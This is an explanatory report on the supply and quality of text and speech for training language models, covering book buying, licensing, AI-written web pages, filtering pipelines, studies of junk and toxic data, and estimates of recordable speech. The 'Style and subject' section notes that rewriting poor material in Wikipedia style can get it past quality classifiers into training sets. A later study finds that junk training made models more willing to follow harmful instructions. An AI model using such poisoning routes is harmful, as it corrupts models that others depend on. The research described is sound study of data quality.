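Some AI companies buy used books in bulk, cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy the paper. The Chinese technology site TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are snapping up used books in bulk"), drawing on reporting by 404 Media in July 2026, describes orders of 1,000 to 1 million books through a broker called ISBNdb. One bookseller's weekly sales rose fivefold. The broker advertises that books printed before 2022 cannot contain AI-written text. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within a year, and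 Alsup ruled that scanning books the company had bought was fair use.

These book purchases add relatively little text. Educating Silicon's estimate for all published books works out to about 117,000 tokens per book, so 5 million books hold only about 0.6 trillion tokens. Developers more likely want books because publishers have edited them and many have never been online.

Publishers can also license their archives, usually to particular companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news sites that blocked every popular AI crawler except one, because they had a deal with its owner. An archive may therefore be available to one developer but not to others. A licence may also cover less than the developer needs. In July 2026 Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier sued Google, alleging that they had let the company use their books for services such as Google Books but not to train its Gemini models.

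Closed platforms and messaging apps hold far more text, about 1,000 trillion tokens each by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, but developers can probably use little of it. End-to-end encryption, as on WhatsApp, prevents even the company that runs the app from reading the messages. Models can also repeat training text word for word, as The New York Times alleges ChatGPT did with its articles, so a model trained on private messages could reveal them to strangers. A company could still train on the public posts on its own platform, but its competitors could not.

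### Web pages that a model wrote

The web now also contains a lot of text from AI models, which some developers prefer to leave out because training on it can make a model worse under some conditions. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24 percent of the text pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained writing that a model had produced or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

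The team sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots going back to 2019 and checked them with two AI-writing detectors. One is a small language model trained on labelled examples. The other, which the team used only on pages containing English, measures how predictable the words are. The team estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing by running them on pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. It estimated how much AI writing they miss by using texts of known origin. It then corrected the raw counts for both kinds of error.

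The published range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent makes the result look more certain than it is. Even after correction, the method put the AI share of pages in 2019 at between 0.8 and 4.9 percent, depending on how well connected the sites were, although the true share was close to zero. One detector caught only 15 percent of AI text in languages other than English, so the team relied on just one other detector for those languages. The 24 percent also includes pages that a person wrote and a model only polished.

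The share of pages containing AI text is much higher among new pages. TMTPost, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, puts it at 51.72 percent of web content published since early 2025. No detector is precise enough to justify the two decimals, but the figure is compatible with the lower share for the whole crawl. If about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were new or rewritten each year, and half of those contained AI text, the overall share would rise by roughly 8 points a year.

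AI text is unevenly spread, which helps developers who want to avoid it. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5 percent of pages at .com addresses but on about 6 percent at .edu and .gov addresses. It was nearly twice as common on English pages as on pages in other languages. Older snapshots of the web haven't changed, so AI writing mostly slows the growth of the stock of human text.

### Scarcity differs by language

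A total in tokens also doesn't show how little text some languages have. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese, compared with 49 percent in English, 6 percent in Spanish and 5 percent in Japanese. The figures come from W3Techs, which classifies websites by language. If Chinese also made up 1.3 percent of usable text, there would be about 1.3 trillion tokens of it, one twenty-fifth of DeepSeek-V4's training total.

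People in China write far more than that, but much of it is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with other developers. Some Chinese publishers have also begun to forbid AI training on their text. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare.

The shortage of Chinese text has not kept Chinese companies from training large models, because a model can learn from text in any language. Most of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3 must have come from other languages, code or text generated by models. The shortage probably weakens these models' knowledge of Chinese institutions and culture more than their general ability. Smaller languages are worse off because they have less text and no comparable state programme to produce more.

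### How far the limits move the date

The next table starts from 100 trillion distinct tokens and demand that grows 2.4-fold a year, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Distinct usable tokens (trillions) | Date when demand equals the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Developers drop all sites closed in January 2025 | 92 | 1 month earlier |
| Twice as many tokens come from closed sites | 84 | 2 months earlier |
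| Developers drop every page with AI text, at the 2026 share | 76 | 4 months earlier |
| Courts enforce restrictive terms of service | about 50 | 9 months earlier |
| Developers add every book ever published | 121 | 3 months later |
| Developers use only openly licensed text | about 2 | before 2024 |

The third row overstates the loss, since most of the archive predates AI writing. Text from closed platforms and messaging apps would add the most to the stock, but it would delay the date by only about a year and a half. Only a general duty to get permission would change the situation completely, mainly by making developers pay for text they now take for free.

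The price of a licence is very uncertain. A publishing executive quoted by TMTPost says AI companies offer about $10 a book for a permanent training licence, and calls that economically unattractive. At 117,000 tokens a book, a trillion tokens would cost about $86 million. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 per work, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). At that rate, a trillion tokens would cost $26 billion. The settlement paid for past piracy, so it is a poor guide to licence prices, but copyright owners will ask for more than $10 if other courts follow the Third Circuit and count lost licence fees as harm.

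## What makes training text good, and what does poor text do to a model?

A developer who pays for text, or who has more web pages than computing time, has to choose what to train on. Nobody has found an agreed way to judge this from the text alone. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) rates documents on 11 scales, which cover such things as organisation, grammar, knowledge and factual accuracy. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) reduces quality to one number, Q, which is 1 for perfectly clean and representative data, and adds it to the Chinchilla formula:

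L(N,D,Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Under this formula, poor text acts like a shortage of text, since lowering Q raises the data penalty just as lowering D does.

Most researchers measure data quality by experiment. They train identical models on equal amounts of two datasets, and whichever gives the better model has the higher quality. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) turned this method into a public competition, known as DCLM, in *DataComp-LM*. They fixed the training recipe, supplied 240 trillion tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, and scored each entrant's selection by how well a model trained on it did on 53 tests. Small models were good enough for the comparison. Across ten ways of selecting text, the scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with those of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which took 15 times as much computing time.

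### From raw web pages to FineWeb-Edu

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, documented a data filter from start to finish in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and tested each step by training models with 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data.

The filter first separates a page's main text from its menus and other clutter. Common Crawl offers plain-text versions of its pages, but these keep much of the clutter, and models did clearly better when trained on text the team extracted itself. Li, Fang and colleagues found a gain of 3 to 4 points on their main score, an average of 22 tests where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Penedo and colleagues then removed adult sites, pages not in English and highly repetitive pages, which left 36 trillion tokens.

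Removing duplicates was harder than the team expected. They split each page into overlapping runs of five words and treated pages that were about 75 percent alike as copies. Doing this across all 96 snapshots, from newest to oldest, left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them were barely better than models trained with the duplicates left in. The method had removed up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots. The pages it kept from a 2013 snapshot had more advertisements, jumbled keyword lists and badly formatted text than the pages it removed, and a model trained on the kept pages did worse than one trained on the removed pages. Good pages probably stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, while spam disappears. The team got better results by removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which is why FineWeb still contains so many duplicates.

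The team then compared more than 50 statistics between a good and a poor sample of pages to find simple filtering rules, and kept the three that helped most. They dropped a page if 12 percent or fewer of its lines ended in punctuation, if a tenth or more of its characters were in repeated lines, or if two thirds or more of its lines were under 30 characters long. Together these rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 percent.

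The last step used a classifier, a small model that sorts pages. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on their value for teaching children up to middle school. The team trained the classifier to imitate those scores, ran it on all the pages that were left, and kept those that scored 3 or more.

| Step | Trillions of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extract text, drop adult, non-English and repetitive pages | 36 |
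| Remove duplicates within each snapshot | 20 |
| Apply rules on punctuation and lines (FineWeb) | 15 |
| Keep pages the classifier rates as educational (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 |

The team then trained models on 350 billion tokens from each version. On the exam questions in 57 subjects that Hoffmann and colleagues had used to compare Chinchilla and Gopher, the score rose from 33 percent with FineWeb to 37 percent with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 46 to 57 percent. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored about as well on the 57-subject exam as one trained on 300 billion tokens of the next best public dataset. The filtering removed 91 percent of FineWeb. A threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

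### Why filtered web text beat hand-picked collections

The DCLM filter is even stricter. Li, Fang and colleagues cleaned the pool with the rules behind RefinedWeb, an earlier public dataset, removed duplicates, and kept the tenth of the remaining text that a classifier scored highest. This left 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this set, scored 64 percent on the 57-subject exam. Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66 percent.

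Their classifier looks only at words and pairs of words, yet it beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was useful. The choice of good examples mattered more than the method. The main score was 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, slightly below the 36.9 that RefinedWeb reached with no quality classifier. It was 41.0 when the examples were instructions with their answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Pages that resemble Wikipedia were less useful than pages that resemble a good explanation. The team also found that human judgments of quality helped little in picking training data.

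Developers had long mixed web text with sources they considered better. A common recipe took 67 percent of its text from Common Crawl and the rest from Wikipedia, books, research papers, computer code and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Li, Fang and colleagues found that adding these sources raised the main score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4 and by 1.4 points when it was RefinedWeb. Adding them to the team's own filtered web text lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9.

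Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how filtered web text can be better than the examples that define quality. A classifier of this kind learns to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. If it does so perfectly, the ranking of a page x depends on a ratio:

p_good(x) / p_web(x)

Here p_good is how likely the page is among the good documents, and p_web is how likely it is on the web as a whole. A page ranks high if it is typical of the good set and rare on the web. The classifier therefore filters the good set too, because dull kinds of document that are common in both places rank low.

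The team tested this on models with 350 million parameters. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions, but past a point it made them worse at predicting the good documents. When the team divided one good set into tenths by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top tenth and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom tenth. Further training on the top tenth alone helped a model with 1.3 billion parameters answer the science questions, while training on the full set did not. Hand-picked collections contain a good deal of mediocre text, which a strong filter removes.

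Hand-picked sources can still be useful. Models trained on the DCLM set were weak at mathematics and programming, and Li, Fang and colleagues added collections of mathematical text and code before training their largest model.

### Style and subject

A classifier's score also depends on a page's style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two NVIDIA classifiers rose even more. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7 percent of the pages changed from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested, so a spammer could get poor material into a training set by rewriting it in this style.

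Part of the problem comes from the large model whose scores the classifier imitates. Three human raters scored 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. That gap may be larger than usual, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the pages from those where rewriting had changed the score most.

FineWeb-Edu also has a larger share of text on education and history than FineWeb does, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on it predicts Wikipedia and scientific papers better than a model trained on FineWeb, but predicts Twitter and Reddit worse. A developer who wants a model that can follow casual talk would therefore prefer FineWeb.

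Newer filters still use this approach. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes one that beat random selection on eight tests, using models of Google's Gemma 3 design trained on 172 billion tokens. It also beat a filter that used FineWeb-Edu's instructions for scoring pages, but the two filters used different language models as judges, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better.

### What junk does to stored knowledge

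Under a fixed training budget, every junk page takes the place of a useful one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether junk also does harm when the model trains on just as much useful text as before. Since nobody can count the facts on the real web, they invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They wrote these facts up as short biographies, with 50 possible sentences for each kind of fact, so that the same fact appeared in many wordings.

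Because the facts are random, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate the least information a model must store to recall them as accurately as it does. They measured this in bits, each enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

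They then added junk text. Seven of every eight training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Training ran eight times longer, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Even so, the model stored up to 20 times less of the useful knowledge. The next table compares several versions of the experiment with training on useful text alone, at 100 appearances per fact.

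| The other 7/8 of the tokens | Encounters with each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen people | 100 | up to 20 times less |
| Rarely seen people | 300 | 3 times less |
| Rarely seen people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | no loss |
| Rarely seen people, with a marker on useful text | 100 | 2 times less |
| Rarely seen people, with a marker on useful text | 300 | no loss |

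The likely reason is that training adjusts the model's parameters to fit every biography, whether or not the person will appear again, and the adjustments for people who never reappear disrupt those for people who do. Biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned them and needed no more correction.

The marker was a single special token at the start of each useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li did not tell the model what it meant, but during training the model learned to prioritize storing the text after it, because the facts there recurred. Developers could do the same by putting a site's address, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each of its pages.

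The web has both kinds of junk. A cookie notice that appears on millions of pages resembles the 1,000 repeated people, and it wastes compute but probably displaces little knowledge. Product serial numbers, an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, resemble the people the model rarely sees. Their experiment is a hard case because the junk had exactly the same form as the useful text. Much real junk looks different from good writing, so a model may be able to tell them apart without a marker.

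### Short, popular posts

Developers sometimes continue to train a finished model on new text, for example to update its knowledge. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested the effect of using social media junk for this. They drew on a million posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk as posts under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. They compared these with posts over 100 tokens that had no reactions. They trained four open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of one kind or the other, and then gave each model the same short training in following instructions.

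The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, which the team trained on several mixtures of data. In one test, the model had to reason step by step through science questions from the harder part of ARC. In the other, it had to find the most common words in a long text.

| Training text | Science questions (%) | Common words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No posts | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| No junk, only long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 83.7 |
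| 20% junk | 71.2 | 83.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 52.3 |

Scores mostly fell as the share of junk rose. The long, unpopular posts also lowered scores, accounting for about a quarter of the total fall on the science questions and a fifth on the word test, so some of the damage comes from training on Twitter posts of any kind. After junk training, the model gave 84 percent of its wrong science answers without reasoning first, probably because it had just learned from very short texts. Popularity mattered separately from length. The science score was 16.6 points below the comparison model's when the team defined junk by popularity alone, and 10 points below when they defined it by length alone.

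The damage was hard to undo. Further training on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, still left the model 17 points short on the science questions. Training on junk also made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, as did training on the long posts, though to a lesser degree.

The team also defined junk as posts that another model judged superficial or sensational. Training on such posts alone cut the science score to 67.7 percent, but when a fifth of the posts were good, the score was 77.6 percent, as high as before. The 1.2 million tokens are less than a ten-millionth of Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, and they did harm because the model was trained on them last and with almost nothing else. The experiment shows the risk of updating a model on a narrow range of text, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of the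 same posts scattered through trillions of tokens.

### A tenth of the mix from 4chan

Developers commonly remove toxic pages, such as those containing insults or hate speech, before pretraining. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text, about 20 billion tokens of C4, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25 percent of the mix.

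Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. On one test, an automatic tool rated the clean model's writing at an average toxicity of 41 out of 100, and that of the model trained on 10 percent 4chan text at nearly 50. But after the team tried to correct both models, the 4chan model was the less toxic of the two. One correction, called steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. With mild steering, the clean model scored 36 and the 4chan model 16, and both were about equally good at predicting ordinary text. With DPO, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores were 39 and 27. When 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training text, toxicity after steering rose again.

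The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, so concepts overlap, and those that rarely appear in training overlap the most. Suppressing toxicity in a model trained on little toxic text therefore disturbs unrelated abilities. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity detected toxic text slightly better in the model whose training data was 25 percent 4chan, by about 1 percentage point on average.

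These are small models, and the result concerns one trait that developers want to recognise and then suppress. Text that makes the raw model worse can still improve the finished one, so the result is compatible with the damage that Xing and colleagues measured. Li, Chen and colleagues included the 4chan text from the start, as a small part of a large mixture, and judged the models after correction.

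### How fast a model learns from a kind of text

All these studies judge text by training models on it. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead use the patterns in a dataset's text to derive how fast the loss falls as the amount of text grows. Their derivation needs two quantities, c and h. The first describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance, with the link between tokens n places apart proportional to 1/n^c. The second describes how much it helps to read further back. If a model uses the previous n tokens, its remaining avoidable uncertainty about the next one is proportional to 1/n^h.

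The derivation has three steps. In a dataset of D tokens, chance produces apparent links of about 1/√D, so a model can detect a real one only if 1/n^c is larger than that. It can therefore use tokens up to a distance of about n = D^(1/2c). Putting this distance into 1/n^h gives

avoidable loss ∝ 1/D^r, with r = h/(2c)

The team measured both quantities in two datasets and then trained small models on growing amounts of each. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, h is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so r is 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, h is 0.265 and c is 0.94, so r is 0.141. The models' losses fell at about the predicted rates.

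At these rates, halving the avoidable loss takes about 42 times as much text for the stories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia, though the margin of error for Wikipedia runs from 65 to 400. Under the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to far larger runs on mixed text, halving the data penalty takes only about 7 times as much text. The theory may not hold at that scale, because the models in these tests could use only a few tens of preceding tokens, while current models use many thousands.

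A high rate doesn't make text good. A model quickly learns to predict simple stories because they contain little that is hard to predict, and for the same reason it learns few facts from them. It learns Wikipedia more slowly but can learn more from it. The rate is useful for estimating how much adding more text of the same kind would help, but the choice between kinds still depends on the model's purpose.

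### Large models and unfiltered text

Most filtering experiments train small models and have more text than the models can use. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite situation, in which text is scarce and compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool, made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it, and trained models of many sizes on the sample and on each version for as many passes as helped. Models with 15 million parameters always did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million or more parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when trained for long enough.

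The team then added junk of their own. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models. Web pages with their words in random order eventually helped them, even when the scrambled pages outnumbered the real ones by at least two to one. Models can still learn from scrambled text because related words stay close together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France. The 20-fold loss that Allen-Zhu and Li found came from junk that looked just like the useful text, whereas a large model can recognise scrambled text and treat it separately. It needs a few words to do so, and the models with scrambled training text lost their advantage on the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the page is scrambled.

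False statements in the same form as true ones would still be harmful, because a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and found that at least ten times as many pages supported the right answer as contradicted it.

Unfiltered text produces better models than filtered text only when training uses an enormous amount of compute. When the sample was 670 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters did better without the RefinedWeb filter after one pass over the text. At 10 billion tokens it took about ten passes, although larger models needed fewer. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would do better than filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. That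 is an extrapolation to 24,000 times as much text, and the experiments left out mixtures of experts, synthetic text and the later stages of training. A run of that size would come in about 2030 if compute kept growing fivefold a year, and later if growth slowed.

The same filter can thus be right for a small model and wasteful for a very large one. Villalobos and colleagues counted 10 to 40 percent of web text as usable, and larger models may raise that share. If developers could use all of it, the stock would be about five times larger than at the middle value of 20 percent, and with demand growing 2.4-fold a year, the shortage would come a little under two years later. But under the 20-token rule, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP needs about 1,800 trillion tokens, more than three times what the indexed web contains. By the time models are large enough to benefit from unfiltered text, a developer who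 follows the rule will already have run out of web text.

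## How much speech is there, and how much of it could be recorded?

People speak roughly 130 trillion tokens' worth of words a day, so four days of speech contain about as many tokens as all the web pages that search engines index. Almost all of it goes unrecorded. One of the largest speech collections a developer has described would be about 1 trillion tokens if transcribed, and it comes from podcasts, audiobooks and news broadcasts, not private conversation. Phones could record much of the rest, so the main obstacles are legal and commercial.

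### Thirteen thousand words a day

*Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much people talk by pooling 22 samples of people who had worn a small audio recorder for several days. The recorder switched on for short clips, typically 30 seconds every 12 minutes, and the wearers didn't know when. Assistants transcribed only the wearer's words, and the team scaled the counts up to a whole day. For example, someone who averaged 8 words per 30-second clip would speak 960 words an hour and 16,320 over 17 waking hours.

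The 2,197 participants spoke 12,792 words a day on average. Half of them spoke fewer than 11,013. The quietest spoke 62 and the most talkative 124,134, which would take nearly 14 hours of nonstop talk at an ordinary pace and so probably reflects a few unusually busy clips. For a world total the average matters, not the median:

12,792 words × 8 billion people ≈ 102 trillion words a day

102 trillion words ÷ 0.8 words per token ≈ 130 trillion tokens a day

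The indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, which is four days of talk.

This extrapolation is very rough. The participants had an average of 164 minutes of usable clips each, or about 6,000 hours in total, which at the average rate contain some 4.5 million words. The estimate for the whole world's speech in a single day is more than 20 million times larger. About 86 percent of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in Switzerland, Serbia and Australia, and none were under ten. The recordings also underrepresent talk at work, where ethical and legal rules limited the use of recorders. Words differ in length between languages, so 0.8 words per token is a poor guide outside English.

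Some of these errors make the estimate too low, and others make it too high. Adults aged 25 to 64 spoke nearly 17,000 words a day. They make up about half of humanity but less than a third of the sample. Teenagers and people over 64 spoke only about 9,000 words a day, and small children presumably say less.

The average may also be falling. A 2007 study by some of the same researchers found that college students spoke almost 16,000 words a day. Across the newer samples, the count fell by about 338 words a day each year between 2005 and 2018, though the uncertainty range is 25 to 652. If the decline has continued at that rate, people now speak about 9,500 words a day each, which comes to 95 trillion tokens a day worldwide. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) assumes 20,000 words a person each day and arrives at 213 trillion tokens. At these rates, people would take between two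 and a half and five and a half days to speak as many tokens as the indexed web contains.

Text on the web accumulates, and a crawler can collect a page years after someone wrote it. Conversations have to be recorded as they happen, so a developer can't collect last year's unrecorded ones.

### An hour of speech in tokens

Speech collections are measured in hours. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a blog post that adds up the words people hear, read and say, uses 150 words a minute as a normal speaking rate. At that rate, an hour of speech contains 9,000 words, or about 11,250 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 100 to 160 words a minute, which works out to 7,500 to 12,000 tokens an hour.

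*SwissGPC v1.0* (2025), which describes a collection of Swiss German podcasts, reports 55.85 million tokens in 4,979 hours of speech, or about 11,200 an hour. This matches the earlier estimate partly by luck, because the software counted each word and punctuation mark as one token, while a language model often splits a word into several.

At 11,250 tokens an hour, 10 million hours of speech make about 0.11 trillion tokens, and a trillion tokens need about 89 million hours. At 150 words a minute, the average person in the sample of Tidwell and colleagues talks for about 85 minutes a day, so about 170,000 people produce a trillion tokens of speech in a year. About 17 million people, roughly the population of the Netherlands, would produce 100 trillion in a year, which equals the number of usable tokens on the indexed web.

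### What developers have collected

Real conversations are the scarcest kind of recording. Research on spoken dialogue has long relied on telephone collections such as Fisher, which has about 2,000 hours, according to *DialogueSidon* (2026). Researchers want each speaker on a separate track, so that a model can learn when people interrupt, overlap or murmur agreement, but few recordings are made that way. *DuplexChat* (2026) uses software to separate the voices in recordings from the internet. This produced 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese dialogue, which the paper describes as by far the largest open resource for training such models.

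Broader collections are larger. *MOSEL* (2024) gathered 950,000 hours of openly licensed speech in the languages of the European Union, almost half of it from YouTube. *YODAS v3* (2026) has over a million hours of YouTube audio in many languages. Its searches were designed to balance the languages, and Arabic and Welsh have the most audio, at about 25,000 hours each. The Welsh total may be too high, because the language labels come from YouTube's own settings and nobody checked them against the audio.

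Companies have used larger collections. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, Udandarao, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) started from more than 10 million hours of web audio, mostly podcasts, interviews and monologues. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, used about ten times as much. Its report, *MiMo-Audio* (2025), gives the size as "over 100 million hours" in one place and "hundreds of millions" in another. The lower figure better fits the last stage of training, which used 2.4 trillion audio tokens at 6.25 a second, or about 107 million hours. The higher figure may describe the audio before filtering.

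The table converts each collection at 11,250 tokens an hour, as if it were all continuous speech in English.

| Collection | Hours | Tokens as text (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher telephone calls | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| *DuplexChat*, two-person dialogue | 415,000 | 4.7 |
| Openly licensed YouTube videos in the Common Pile | 470,000 | 5.3 |
| *MOSEL*, languages of the European Union | 950,000 | 11 |
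| *YODAS v3*, YouTube in many languages | over 1 million | 11 |
| Training data for Whisper v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser | 5 million | 56 |
| Apple's web audio | over 10 million | 110 |
| Xiaomi's audio | over 100 million | 1,100 |

If transcribed, Xiaomi's whole collection would contain about 3 percent as much text as DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. Each of the open collections holds less than a hundredth as much text as FineWeb-Edu, the heavily filtered set of educational web pages. Developers collect this audio mainly to build models that listen and speak, and the amount of text understates its value for that purpose.

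### YouTube

YouTube is the largest archive of recorded speech that outsiders can measure. The research firm Omdia estimated that it held 29 billion videos in December 2025, with a total running time of 280,000 years, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). That is about 2.5 billion hours. Ten years of uploads at the rate Villalobos and colleagues used for video would total about 2.6 billion hours, which is close to Omdia's figure. If every second of YouTube contained speech at 150 words a minute, the archive would hold about 28 trillion tokens. That is less than DeepSeek's training total, and a year of uploads would add only 3 trillion.

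The real figure is lower, because many videos contain little or no talk. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst drew a random sample of videos and sorted part of it by hand. Nearly 30 percent were about video games, some without narration, and others were silent slideshows or barely audible clips a few seconds long (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, 2023). YouTube also has a great deal of music. If a third of the running time were talk, which is only a guess, YouTube would hold about 9 trillion tokens.

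Shorts, YouTube's very short videos, make up over 90 percent of new uploads but probably add few hours of speech. In the *YODAS v3* collection, the 1.2 million videos longer than ten minutes account for 950,000 of its roughly one million hours.

Some of what is left is close to everyday speech. The random sample included friends playing a game together with their microphones on, and recordings of Zoom meetings that would interest only colleagues who had missed them. Almost 5 percent of the videos had no views. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, add family birthdays and school board meetings to these examples. They explain that software handles such videos poorly because they can have background noise, cheap microphones, several people talking at once, or friends who switch between two languages.

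If YouTube has 7 percent of all internet video, as Villalobos and colleagues assumed, its 28 trillion tokens imply about 400 trillion for all internet video. This estimate assumes that people talk continuously in every video.

### Podcasts, calls and meetings

Podcasts add less than their popularity suggests. A show that publishes an hour every week produces about 585,000 tokens a year, about as many as five books contain. It would take 1.7 million such shows to produce a trillion tokens in a year, and many shows have shorter episodes. The average episode in *SwissGPC v1.0*, for example, lasts 21 minutes.

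Work calls could supply much more. A million call-centre agents who each spend four hours of every working day on the phone would produce a billion hours of conversation a year, or about 11 trillion tokens. A million one-hour online meetings every working day would add 250 million hours a year, or nearly 3 trillion tokens. These are illustrations, not counts of existing recordings, but at this scale a few large companies could hold more recorded talk than all podcasts combined. Each company has access only to its own recordings, and customers who agreed to be recorded may not have agreed to let their calls train a model.

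### Talk that repeats itself

Much speech repeats what people have said before. Families discuss the same meals and errands every week, and a call-centre agent may read the same script forty times in a day. A model learns little from more copies of the same exchange after the first few, so the figure of 130 trillion tokens a day overstates how much a model could learn from speech.

The right discount is uncertain, but even a large one leaves a lot of new speech. If only one token in a hundred were new, people would still produce 1.3 trillion new tokens a day and match the indexed web in about 13 months. If only one in a thousand were new, it would take about 11 years. The web total needs a discount too, since only about a fifth of its tokens are usable after filtering.

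Repetition is a more serious problem for existing collections, because they are much smaller. Xiaomi's audio includes audiobooks and news broadcasts, and an audiobook adds no new facts for a developer who already has the book's text. Transcripts can also contain repetition that isn't in the audio, because speech recognition software sometimes gets stuck and writes the same phrase over and over. Udandarao and colleagues discard any transcript in which the same run of 15 tokens appears more than five times.

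### Permission to use public recordings

People are not always allowed to train AI on recordings that anyone can play. Lawyers advised *The People's Speech* (2021), a project to build an openly licensed collection, that a site's terms of service might forbid downloading audio even when the audio's owner had released it under an open licence. The team took its recordings from archive.org, which had 52,500 hours with transcripts and a licence that allowed commercial use. The video site Vimeo had about 1,500 such hours.

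The licence labels are unreliable. People upload other people's videos to YouTube and mark them as free to use, so Kandpal and colleagues picked more than 2,000 channels by hand for the Common Pile's 470,000 hours. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) relied on YouTube's own filter for openly licensed videos, but when the time came to publish the data, about half the videos had no licence information and some had disappeared.

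According to McGrady and colleagues, The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Google had both used text from YouTube to train language models, and that OpenAI had built its Whisper software to transcribe the videos. Google has an advantage over its rivals because it owns YouTube.

### Consent to record private talk

Recording private conversations requires consent from people who are not customers of the company collecting the recordings. US federal law lets a person record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. California and about ten other states require everyone's consent, and in California a person recorded secretly can sue for $5,000 per violation. In Germany, recording someone's private words without permission is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

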